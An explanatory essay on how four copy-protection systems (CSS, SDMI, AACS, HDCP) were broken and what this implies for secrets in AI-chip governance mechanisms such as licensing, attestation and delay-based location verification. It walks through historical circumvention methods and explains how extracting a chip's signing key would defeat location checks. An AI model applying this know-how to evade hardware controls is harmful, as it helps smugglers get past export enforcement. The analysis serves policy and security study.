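# Broken copy protection (CSS, SDMI, AACS, HDCP) and what it implies for secrets in AI chips

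## Secrets stored in devices that an opponent owns

Digital rights management (DRM) limits what the owner of a copy or a device can do with protected content. For example, it might let someone play a film but not copy it, or play it only on licensed equipment. Between 1999 and 2010, hobbyists and academic researchers defeated four DRM systems. The Content Scramble System (CSS) on DVDs and the music watermarks of the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) relied on secret designs. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) on Blu-ray discs and High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) on video cables had published designs but relied on secret keys. All four systems needed something to stay secret inside products sold to the people they were meant to restrain.

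AI chips now raise the same problem. The United States restricts sales of its most powerful chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Several proposals would make the chips report their location or stop working without permission. Functions like these are called on-chip governance mechanisms. The obvious objection is that film studios also relied on secrets stored in devices, and attackers extracted them. The strength of this objection depends on what the secret is, where it is stored, and what an attacker gains by extracting it.

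### The receiver as attacker

Ordinary encryption protects two parties from a third. When a customer logs in to a bank, both the customer and the bank want to keep the key secret. An eavesdropper sees only encrypted traffic and can learn very little from it if the cipher is sound.

DRM uses the same ciphers in a much worse position. A studio sells an encrypted disc, and the player has to decrypt it to show the film, so the player has to contain the key. The player's owner is the intended viewer but may also be an attacker, and the studio cannot tell which buyers are attackers. An attacker who owns the player has unlimited time and can buy another if the first one breaks. Without breaking the cipher, they can read the player's memory while a film plays, disturb its power supply to force errors, or grind the chip open and examine it under a microscope.

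The secret number in the player is a device key, which lets a product decrypt content or prove that it is licensed. A disc player, for example, uses its device key to unlock the key to a particular film. A licensing authority may compute all device keys from one master key, and anyone who obtains that master key can make valid keys for unlicensed players.

If a single device key leaks, the authority can revoke it, which makes it useless for new content or new connections. The leaked key will still open discs released before the revocation, but not those made afterwards. Revocation is a poor defence against a class break, an attack that, once found, works on every device of a type with almost no extra effort. A free program that opens any disc in a given format is a class break. Extracting the key from one player in a laboratory is not, because the attacker has to start again on the next player.

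Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state, which a remote party can check. Some multiplayer games use it to exclude players whose computers are running altered software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's owner. For example, a phone can decrypt a streamed film inside its TEE so that no other program on the phone can access the decrypted video.

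### Designs, shared keys and unique keys

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the equipment and everything about the system except the key becomes public. This rule is practical because an army can change a key much more easily than a machine already issued to every regiment.

A secret design is therefore an especially fragile thing for a manufacturer to depend on. If one person takes one unit apart and publishes the design, the secret is lost for every unit sold. A revocation list doesn't help, because the design has no key to revoke.

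A key shared by many devices is somewhat better, since the maker can replace it in later products. But extracting it from one player exposes every player of that model. The authority then has to either tolerate the leak or revoke the key, which stops every honest customer who bought that model from playing new films.

If each device has its own key, an attacker who opens one device gets only that device's key, and the authority can revoke it without affecting the others. This advantage disappears if the master key leaks, or if the device keys are related in a way that lets someone work out the master key from a handful of them. It also shrinks if extraction is easy enough to repeat on each device, because a thousand extractions do much the same damage as one class break.

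### What the anti-circumvention rule forbids

The industries also relied on law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It separately forbids making, importing or supplying tools for circumvention. The ban covers tools that are designed primarily for circumvention, have only limited commercial use apart from it, or are marketed for it.

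The DMCA's ban on circumvention tools covers devices that defeat copy controls or access controls, while its ban on the act of circumvention covers only access controls. A measure "effectively" controls access if, in ordinary operation, a user needs authorised information or an authorised process to get at the work, so weak protection can qualify. The law has conditional exceptions for encryption research, security testing and reverse engineering to make programs work together, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions for particular uses. Wilful violation for commercial gain is a crime, with up to five years in prison for a first offence.

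All of this protects copyrighted works. A rule about which country a processor may be located in is based on export control law instead.

### Operating licences and verification

The argument for building export rules into hardware is that they are hard to enforce from outside. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The Financial Times traced $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips that reached China in three months. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers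 are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) set out an influential early design with two main components. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The first component is an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A hardened security module on the chip checks that the licence is current and that the firmware (the chip's built-in software) is valid and up to date, and blocks the chip from running if either check fails. The second component is verification, which lets the chip's user prove a claim about what the chip is doing, such as how much computation went into training a model, without handing over the data. A TEE produces the proof through remote attestation, so the distant party has grounds to believe that the user has not forged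 it.

Licensing and attestation can depend on different secrets. If a licence is a message signed by the manufacturer, the manufacturer can keep the signing key, and the chip needs only the matching public key, which isn't secret. An attacker would have to disable the licence check or make the chip skip it. Attestation is more exposed because the chip itself must sign messages, so its private key must be stored in hardware the owner possesses.

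Much of the technology already exists. CNAS points to the iPhone, which refuses unauthorised applications, and to Google, which remotely checks that the chips in its own data centres are uncompromised. But these are mostly friendly settings, and CNAS acknowledges that companies do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, as export enforcement would require. It therefore distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial uses, and recommends proceeding in stages. Early licences could arrive as firmware updates. Tamper-evident chips, which show lasting signs of interference, would come next and would suffice where inspectors can occasionally visit. Tamper-proof chips, which prevent interference, would come later and make visits less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware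 security in 18 months to four years, and recommended public prizes for finding security flaws in existing AI chips.

### Checking a location by the speed of light

Checking a chip's location is a narrower task. Satellite positioning is a poor fit because the signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared several methods and judged delay-based schemes the most promising.

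1. The verifier keeps a list of chips, with a public key for each and the place where each is supposed to be.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location near that place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key.
5. The verifier converts the delay into a maximum distance.

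The last step converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *d* = *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Each millisecond of delay therefore adds 150 kilometres to the maximum. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is some 2,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take almost 17 milliseconds even over a perfect connection. Each landmark places the chip within a circle, so with several landmarks the chip must be where the circles overlap.

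The owner can easily add delay to make the chip look further away, but cannot remove delay to make it look closer. A quick answer therefore proves that whatever signed it is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because a congested network or a slow signature can cause the same delay as distance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell one data centre from the one next door.

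The server's check locates the private key that signs the reply, so it shows where the chip is only if the key is still inside it. A smuggler who moves the chip to Shenzhen gains nothing by leaving an ordinary computer in Malaysia to forward the server's question, because forwarding delays the reply. But if the smuggler extracts the key and copies it to the computer in Malaysia, that computer can reply promptly and correctly for as long as the checks continue.

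Current hardware already contains that key. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that NVIDIA's documentation shows it is embedded in the processors, and researchers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100. Cost estimates differ. IAPS expects a software-only scheme to cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer also credits IAPS with an estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The lower estimate looks more plausible if verifiers rent the servers, as in the H100 demonstration, which ran on Google's cloud. Either amount is small compared with the value of a single large smuggled shipment.

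### The position in early December 2026

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House version would have the Secretary of Commerce set standards for "chip security mechanisms" (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The amended bill does not require location pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's description of three ways to comply: facility inspections, company attestations (declarations, not cryptographic proofs), and signals from the chip. Only the signals, or pings, need a secret inside the hardware. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, counts about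 four options in the committee's text and reads it as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department, which would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, since a company with notice can move the evidence. That objection seems right whether or not pings are required.

Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether pings are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

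The bill is not yet law. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on November 10 that three chip measures were candidates for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including them on December 3, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the package needed. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the defence bill's text, so the list of options could still change.

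On November 30 NVIDIA announced, on its own initiative, that it "will require" "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The announcement gives no starting date for the requirement, although some coverage, including EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, dates it from November 30.

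Fleet Intelligence combines readings from the server with communication delay, EconoTimes reports. An earlier Reuters report, summarised by The Decoder, described NVIDIA's location software as an optional program that customers install themselves and that uses the processor's confidential computing features, NVIDIA's version of a TEE. A contractual requirement to run such a program may be enough for an established cloud company that wants to keep buying chips, but a shell company that plans to relabel its stock and disappear has no reason to comply. NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites to check that its products are still where they should be.

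## CSS and SDMI: protection that relied on a secret design

The Content Scramble System (CSS) also depended on contracts with companies that wanted to stay in the market. The electronics makers Matsushita and Toshiba offered it to the Hollywood studios in 1996, and the studios began selling DVDs early the next year. Hundreds of manufacturers licensed it, according to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, the main American ruling on CSS, from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The licence cost only an administrative fee, but it required manufacturers to keep the design and the keys secret and to build players from which a buyer could not extract them. Because the manufacturers shared one design, a single careless one could expose it for all the others.

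### From player key to film

A DVD film sat behind three layers of keys. A title key encrypted the film, a disc key encrypted the title key, and player keys (the device keys of CSS) encrypted the disc key. Each disc carried 409 encrypted copies of its disc key, each made with a different player key. A licensed player held at least one of those player keys. The sequence for playing a disc appears in Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) and, in more detail, in the analysis by Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*:

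1. The player finds the copy of the disc key that matches its player key, and decrypts it.
2. It tests the result against a five-byte check value on the disc. If the test fails, it tries its next player key.
3. It uses the disc key to decrypt the title key.
4. It uses the title key to decrypt the film.

The 409 copies let the licensing authority revoke a player key. If key 213 leaked, the authority could leave copy 213 off new discs, and players with other keys would still work. The disc drive and the player also had to authenticate each other, so that an unlicensed player could not read the keys on the disc.

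### How DeCSS appeared

In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, was discussing in online chat rooms how to play DVDs without a licensed player. He later said he wanted to watch them on Linux, a free operating system. No Linux player existed, partly because many Linux programmers publish their source code, so they could not promise to keep CSS secret.

On September 11 Johansen and someone called "mdx" discussed looking for a player that protected its keys badly. By September 22 a third person, "the nomad", had reverse-engineered one, a software player sold as Xing, and worked out the decryption algorithm. mdx passed the resulting code to Johansen. Derek Fawcus had separately written code for the authentication step. Johansen combined the two and added a simple interface. On October 6 he posted the result, DeCSS, a Windows program that saved a decrypted copy of a film to the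 hard disk.

The Oslo court accepted that the Xing player had not protected its keys at all, based on Johansen's testimony and a chat message from the nomad. It heard no contrary evidence. The appeal judges found the keys "more or less" unprotected (Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues, 2003, *The Norwegian DVD case*). The New York court credited Johansen and two pseudonymous helpers with the reverse engineering. The Norwegian account, in which the nomad did the reverse engineering, is probably more accurate, because the Norwegian courts examined the chat logs in detail.

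Johansen accidentally posted the source code along with the program. He withdrew it the same day, fearing that the authority would revoke the Xing key and stop DeCSS from working on new discs, but Brian Demsky had already downloaded it. The next day, Demsky wrote to Johansen that he was searching for the other player keys at 2.5 million guesses a second on a 450 MHz processor. At that speed, one computer would take about five days to try every possible key. Demsky sent Johansen about 400 keys on October 9, two days after that message, so he presumably had several computers or a shortcut. Revoking the Xing key would have achieved very little after that.

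### Eighteen seconds without a player key

On October 25 someone anonymously posted the DeCSS source code to a mailing list for Linux video developers. Frank Stevenson downloaded it that day. By October 30, as he reported in *More on CSS* (1999), he had published three attacks on the cipher.

CSS keys are 40 bits long, which allows 2^40 values, or about 1.1 trillion. The cipher uses 16 of those bits to start one generator of pseudo-random bytes and the other 24 to start a second, then adds the two streams together. Stevenson's first attack requires six known bytes of the combined stream. The attacker guesses the starting state of the first generator, subtracts its output to find the state of the second, and checks the guess against the later bytes. There are only 2^16, or 65,536, possible guesses, so the other 24 bits of the key add almost no protection against this attack.

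CSS adds an extra scrambling step when it encrypts one key with another. Stevenson's second attack reverses this step with 256 guesses, provided the attacker knows both the encrypted and decrypted versions of a key. Anyone with one working player key can meet this condition by decrypting the disc key, because the disc also holds 408 other encrypted copies of it. They can then compare the decrypted key with each copy to work out the player key that made it. Stevenson described a "deluge" of player keys on the mailing list soon after he posted this attack.

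The third attack needs no player key at all. It exploits the check value that a player uses in step 2. This value is the disc key encrypted with itself, so anyone who knows the algorithm can test a guess at the disc key using only the disc. Trying all 2^40 guesses would be slow, but Stevenson found that the attacker can guess the 16-bit state of the first generator and one intermediate byte, and calculate nearly everything else, with two possibilities left over each time. The work is then

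2^16 × 2^8 × 2 = 2^25 steps, or about 34 million.

Stevenson's attack had to try about 2^25 values, 32,768 times fewer than the 2^40 in a full search. On a 450 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary home processor of the time, it recovered a disc key in under 18 seconds. A full search at the same pace would have taken almost a week.

This third attack matters most for the comparison with AI chips, because it doesn't require breaking into a player. Even if every manufacturer had stored its player keys in a chip that nobody could open, an attacker could still have bought a disc, run Stevenson's program and had the disc key within 18 seconds. Revoking player keys would not have helped either, because the attack doesn't use one. At most, better hardware might have delayed the discovery of the algorithm, which the nomad got from a software player.

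US export law was partly responsible for the weakness of CSS. When the industry designed CSS, the law restricted exports of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, and Stevenson noted that such a limit is meant to keep exported encryption breakable by brute force. A longer key would have defeated a search like Demsky's, but not necessarily Stevenson's shortcuts, which exploit the cipher's structure and made it far weaker than the export rules required.

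Secrecy protected CSS for about two and a half years, but it also kept outside cryptographers from examining the cipher, which Stevenson broke within five days of seeing it. By the summer of 2000, more than five million American households owned DVD players, and the New York court noted that replacing CSS might make those players obsolete.

### The courts in New York and Oslo

Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, put DeCSS on the magazine's website in November 1999. Eight studios sued him and two others in January 2000 under the DMCA's ban on circumvention tools. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, quickly ordered him to take the program down. Corley complied but kept linking to other sites that offered it, nearly 500 of them by July.

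Corley's lawyers argued that the DMCA did not protect CSS because a 40-bit cipher was too weak to "effectively" control access. Kaplan rejected this in August 2000. He wrote that their reading would limit the law to measures nobody could circumvent, which don't need legal protection. He also rejected a defence based on the exception for reverse engineering, because Corley had not done any and had not posted DeCSS solely to make programs work together. He held that computer code is a form of expression but that the government can still regulate what it does. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001 as *Universal v. Corley*, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*.

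The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that anyone had decrypted a film with DeCSS and then sent it over the internet. Kaplan thought this hardly mattered. He compared posting DeCSS to printing the combination of a bank vault in a national newspaper, after which the bank has to change the lock even if nobody robs it. The comparison describes a class break well, although, as Kaplan pointed out, a bank can change its lock much more easily than the studios could replace CSS.

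In Norway, prosecutors charged Johansen under a law against breaking into other people's data and asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. The Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003. It reasoned that someone who buys a legally made DVD is entitled to watch the film, even in a way the producer did not intend. It also found that DeCSS had lawful uses and that nobody had proved that anyone had used it on illegally obtained films. The appeal judges unanimously upheld the acquittal in December 2003, and the prosecutors announced on January 5, 2004, that they would not appeal further, as EDRi's *Norway* (2004) reported.

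The American and Norwegian courts applied different laws. The American statute banned supplying the tool, whatever its author's motives, while a conviction under the Norwegian one required unauthorised access to data. Neither case could make CSS secret again. Skjæggestad and colleagues blamed CSS's failure more on inadequate protection than on any special effort by the people who broke it.

### Watermarks that an attacker only has to damage

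The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium led by the recording industry, wanted to add a watermark to the sound itself because music on an ordinary CD isn't encrypted. A watermark is a change to a recording that people can't hear but a device can detect, such as a faint echo with a particular delay. A music player that detects the watermark can block copying or playback of the song.

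SDMI appears to have planned to use both a robust mark, which survives compression and conversion between formats, and a fragile mark, which does not. A player could reject a song if it detected the robust mark but the fragile one was damaged, since this would indicate that someone had compressed the song, perhaps to share it online.

Removing a watermark is easier than breaking a cipher. An encrypted song stays encrypted if an attacker alters it slightly, but a slight change to a watermarked song may remove the mark and leave perfectly good music. The attacker does not need to read or even find the hidden message. The team that later broke SDMI's watermarks made this point in a question-and-answer page, which Horns (2000) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*. The team added that every SDMI player would have to contain the secret method for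 detecting the mark, so someone would eventually extract it.

### The challenge of September 2000

SDMI invited the public to attack six candidate technologies, labelled A to F, between September 15 and October 8, 2000. Four were watermarks. For each, SDMI supplied one song with and without a watermark, and a second song in watermarked form only. Contestants had to remove the mark from the second song without making it sound different. They had no documentation or detection software, only an online checker that reported whether an attempt had succeeded. According to eWeek's *Sound Hack?* (2001), the checker took six to eight hours to reply. Its results did not show whether a failed attempt had left the mark intact or damaged the music too much.

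A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, entered the challenge. It gave up its claim to the $10,000 prize, because winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The team's paper, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Lines*, describes successful attacks on all four watermarks:

- Technology A added pairs of faint echoes whose delays changed 50 times a second. The team measured how watermarking had altered the frequencies of the first song, and reversed that alteration in the second.
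- Technology B left narrow gaps in the sound at around 2,800 and 3,500 hertz. The team filled them with random values.
- Technology C added short bursts at around 1,350 hertz. Filtering out that frequency worked, and so did shifting the pitch of the whole song by about a quarter tone.
- For technology F, the team slightly sped up and slowed down the music, so that no sound moved by more than about 0.6 milliseconds.

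The attack on A required almost no understanding of the watermark. When the team studied the watermark further, they found what appeared to be the same scheme in a patent. The patent belonged to Aris, which had become part of the watermarking firm Verance, and anyone who knew what to search for could apparently have found the supposedly secret design there.

The other two technologies, D and E, were meant to stop people from compiling their own CDs. D added a very quiet track, about a twentieth of a second long, that a player could check against the album's table of contents. The team found only 16 bits of information in it, repeated five times. That allows 65,536 different tracks, which would all fit on a single CD. But SDMI's checker for D rejected even SDMI's own correct examples, so the team could not confirm its analysis. The team did not attempt E, for which SDMI had supplied no music.

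SDMI disputed the result and officially found that only one of the six technologies had failed, eWeek reported. Part of the disagreement was about sound quality. SDMI's online checker had accepted the attacks on all four watermarks, but SDMI then held listening tests with "golden ears", people with unusually acute hearing. Craver and colleagues report that both attacks on watermark C passed these tests, which would fit SDMI's finding of one failure. They acknowledge a debate about whether the other attacks damaged the music, but were confident that they could refine those attacks with more samples.

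The researchers have the stronger argument. They had only three weeks, three short clips for each watermark and a slow checker. Someone who owned an SDMI player could have tested as many versions of a song as they liked and seen each result immediately. People who download compressed music also do not usually demand sound quality that would satisfy an expert listener.

### The letter to Felten

The team planned to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On April 9 Matthew Oppenheim, a senior executive at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and secretary of the SDMI Foundation, wrote to Felten. He warned that disclosure "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA (Oppenheim, 2001), and asked the team to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. He explained that Verance's watermark was already in commercial use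 and that parts of it were trade secrets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, published the letter as *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*.

Discussions with the universities' lawyers followed. The plaintiffs' lawyer later told the court that Princeton's general counsel had described daily and sometimes hourly conversations, and that Rice had hired outside lawyers in case of a lawsuit. The workshop's programme chair pulled the paper, and a higher committee reinstated it the next day. Felten and his co-authors withdrew it anyway, and on April 26 he read out a statement instead of giving the talk.

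Oppenheim then said that SDMI had never meant to sue the team. His statement, which appears with *A Copy of the Letter Professor Felten Received from the RIAA* (2001), is hard to reconcile with the letter's warning that disclosure "would subject" the researchers to enforcement actions. The RIAA and SDMI later conceded that the letter had been too strong and threatening.

On June 6 the team, represented by EFF, sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the Justice Department, seeking a declaration that it had a right to publish. The industry promised not to sue over the paper, and Craver and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington in August. On November 28 Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the lawsuit because no real dispute remained. The US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001) shows him repeatedly pressing the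 team's lawyer to name a paper that the defendants still objected to. The team decided not to appeal. Felten said in EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) that he would have preferred an enforceable ruling, but would take the government and the industry at their word.

The threat did not keep these flaws secret. A French team had already published its attacks online by January 2001. *Analysis of attacks on SDMI audio watermarks* (Wu, Craver and colleagues, 2001), a second paper from Felten's group, came out at another conference because the organisers had already put it on their CDs when the group tried to withdraw it. The main paper appeared about four months late. SDMI's rules for the challenge probably did more harm to the research itself than the threat did, because they allowed contestants to use the music samples for only three weeks. Felten's group says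 this left some of its results incomplete.

The effect on later research is harder to judge. The Department of Justice (2001) argued that the DMCA did not cover the team's work, and that the researchers kept publishing what they claimed the law had "chilled". But published papers are poor evidence about work that researchers abandoned or never began. EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* lists declarations from scientists who told the court that the law was stifling their field, including one who was withholding flaws he had found in HDCP. These witnesses supported the lawsuit, and their declarations cannot show how much research was lost. Still, a legal threat is much more likely to stop a professor, whose name and employer are on the paper, than an anonymous attacker like the nomad, so it tends to silence the people who would have told the manufacturer about a flaw.

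## AACS and HDCP: published designs with secret keys

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protected Blu-ray discs and their short-lived rival, HD DVD, avoided the two weaknesses that had ruined CSS. The companies behind it, including Disney, Sony, Intel and Microsoft, released the specification in April 2005. Anyone can still read it in *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) from AACS LA, the body that licenses the system. The keys were 128 bits instead of 40, which made them too long to guess.

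### How a disc shuts out a player

CSS discs stored a separate copy of the disc key for each player key, but AACS allows too many player keys for this. It has room for about 2 billion sets of them, according to a reader's comment on *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Two billion copies of a 16-byte key would take up 32 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds.

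AACS encrypts each disc's "media key" once for each group of players. The disc stores these encrypted copies in a media key block, which a player also uses to find its group. Every player in a group can compute the same processing key, which decrypts that group's copy.

If the authority revokes player 3 in a system of eight players, numbered 1 to 8, new discs carry a copy of the media key for the group "everyone except 3". If it later revokes player 6 as well, new discs carry two copies, one for "1 to 4 except 3" and one for "5 to 8 except 6". The block grows with the number of revoked players, not the number sold.

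This works because of the device keys that each player receives at the factory. Player 3 can use its device keys to compute the processing key of any group that includes it, but not of a group that leaves it out. A player plays a disc in four steps:

1. It finds its group in the media key block and computes the processing key.
2. It uses the processing key to decrypt the media key.
3. It combines the media key with an identifier on the disc, the volume ID, to get a volume key.
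4. It uses the volume key to decrypt the title keys, which decrypt the film.

An attacker can target any of these keys. A title key decrypts one film. A processing key decrypts every disc that uses the same grouping, if the attacker can also get each disc's volume ID. Device keys are the most useful, because an attacker can derive new processing keys from them until the authority revokes them. Before the first revocation, the authority had no reason to change the grouping, so one processing key worked on many discs.

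### Keys in a computer's memory

On December 26, 2006, a user called muslix64 on Doom9, a forum about video decryption, posted a program for copying HD DVDs. The program included no keys. muslix64 reported finding keys in a computer's main memory while a software player was showing a film, and said this was not difficult. Other forum members soon did the same with WinDVD, a commercial player, and by mid-January a decrypted copy of the film *Serenity* was on a private file-sharing site.

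Each of these keys decrypted only one film. On February 11, 2007, another forum member, arnezami, posted "Processing Key found!!!" This key, which became famous by its first two bytes, "09 F9", worked on all existing discs, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS*. AACS LA told Computerworld that it was investigating. Soon afterwards, a third forum member used a similar method to recover a device key from WinDVD 8, according to Engadget's *AACS cracked again*.

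The 09 F9 key was extracted, though many people called its publication a leak. Nobody at AACS LA or a manufacturer is known to have given the key away. arnezami described watching the computer's memory while a disc played, without using a debugger or altering any program. arnezami also refused to name the player, to avoid giving AACS LA "extra legal ammunition" against its maker. The key did not identify the player either, because a group of players shared it.

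### The takedown notices and Digg

On April 17, 2007, AACS LA began sending DMCA notices demanding removal of the key, including one that asked Google to drop it from search results. Accounts of the number of notices vary from dozens to hundreds. Boing Boing's *New AACS processing key leaks onto the net* (2007) reported hundreds.

On May 1 Digg, a news site where users voted stories onto the front page, received a letter. It deleted stories containing the key and banned people who reposted it. Users kept posting the key and voting for it until links to it filled the front page. Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, then promised to stop deleting it, whatever the consequences. People put the key on T-shirts, in songs and in a flag whose colours encoded it. A web search found nearly 300,000 pages with the key on May 2 and almost 700,000 two days later.

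AACS LA said on May 7 that its notices had asked only for the removal of circumvention tools, including keys, not discussion. That distinction is hard to apply when the tool is a 16-byte number that fits in a headline. The notices also had little left to protect, because anyone who wanted to copy discs had been able to get the key since February, and AACS LA had announced on April 16 that the key would not work on new discs.

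### A hundred days to revoke a key

AACS was built to recover from this kind of attack, as Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* pointed out in February 2007, but it was unclear how well the recovery would work. The cryptography worked, and customers who got the new discs early found that the published keys no longer opened them. Owners of the affected software players had to install an update before they could watch new films.

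The first discs to exclude the old keys were due in shops on May 22, a hundred days after arnezami's post. Much of the delay came from a contract in which, according to Princeton CITP, AACS LA had promised manufacturers 90 days' notice before revoking their keys, so that they could update their products. On May 17, five days before the discs' official release, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program, AnyDVD, to handle them. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it in reserve until AACS LA had revoked the others. An anonymous commenter posted a new processing key on the Princeton blog on May 23, and arnezami confirmed it a week later.

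If each revocation takes about 90 days, an attacker using SlySoft's tactic needs only about four new player keys a year to keep opening every disc. Shorter notice would speed up revocation, but Princeton CITP estimated that pressing and shipping discs would still take at least several weeks.

AACS LA could at least find out which player SlySoft had attacked. Another reader of the blog explained that it could press a test disc that only half of all players can open, see whether AnyDVD can copy it, and keep halving the set of suspects. With 2 billion sets of keys, this would take about 31 test discs. But a third reader pointed out that a flaw that exposes one hardware player's keys probably also exposes those of the next unit off the same production line. AACS LA could then either keep revoking single units indefinitely or disable the whole model.

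DeCSS kept opening new DVDs without updates, but revocation meant that a Blu-ray copying program needed a steady supply of new keys. Attackers found these keys in places such as software updates and the firmware of Sony's PlayStation 3, according to *Full AACSess*, a talk published by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

### AACS 2 and Intel's enclave

For 4K discs (Ultra HD Blu-ray), AACS LA went back to a secret design. Manufacturers had to sign strict confidentiality agreements to see the AACS 2 specification. AACS LA also tried to stop attackers from reading keys in the computer's memory. CCC reports that on a PC, the discs played only in CyberLink's PowerDVD on Windows 10, with an Intel processor from the seventh to tenth generations. Those processors had Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's TEE, which runs code in a protected "enclave". The decryption ran entirely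 inside the enclave, so arnezami's method would have revealed nothing useful.

Copies of the discs appeared online in 2017 anyway, followed by dozens of AACS 2 keys. TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes* reports that by December AnyDVD could use those keys to copy Ultra HD discs, and drive makers were patching security holes. A few dozen keys are a much smaller loss than a processing key for the whole format, so AACS 2 did better than its predecessor for a while.

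The dependence on SGX then hurt paying customers. AACS LA had tied a disc format that has to last for decades to a processor feature that Intel could withdraw. Intel left SGX out of most of its newer PC processors, and some updates disabled it on older machines. Users of the VideoHelp forum report that PowerDVD can no longer play the discs on these computers, though it can play a film copied with an unlicensed program.

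### HDCP and the arithmetic of its keys

Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to protect video on the cable between a player and a screen. The two devices must agree on an encryption key without sending it over the cable, and each must check that the other is licensed.

Every device has a public vector *v*, a list of numbers that it announces, and a private vector *u*, which it must hide. The licensing authority computes the private vector from a secret matrix *S*, the master key of the whole system:

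*u* = *Sv*

When two devices connect, they exchange public vectors. Each device multiplies the entries of its own private vector by the matching entries of the other's public vector and adds up the results. Both get the same number, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper sees the public vectors but cannot compute the key without a private one.

A version with two entries instead of HDCP's 40 shows how this works. Let *S* have the rows (3, 5) and (5, 2).

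| Device | Public vector *v* | Private vector *u* = *Sv* |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3, 5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (5, 2) |
| C | (1, 1) | (8, 7) |

If A connects to B, A computes 3×0 + 5×1 = 5 and B computes 5×1 + 2×0 = 5, so they agree. C's public vector is the sum of A's and B's, so its private vector is also the sum of theirs, (3, 5) + (5, 2) = (8, 7). Someone who has opened A and B can work out C's secret without opening C. In this small example, the private vectors of A and B together also make up all of *S*.

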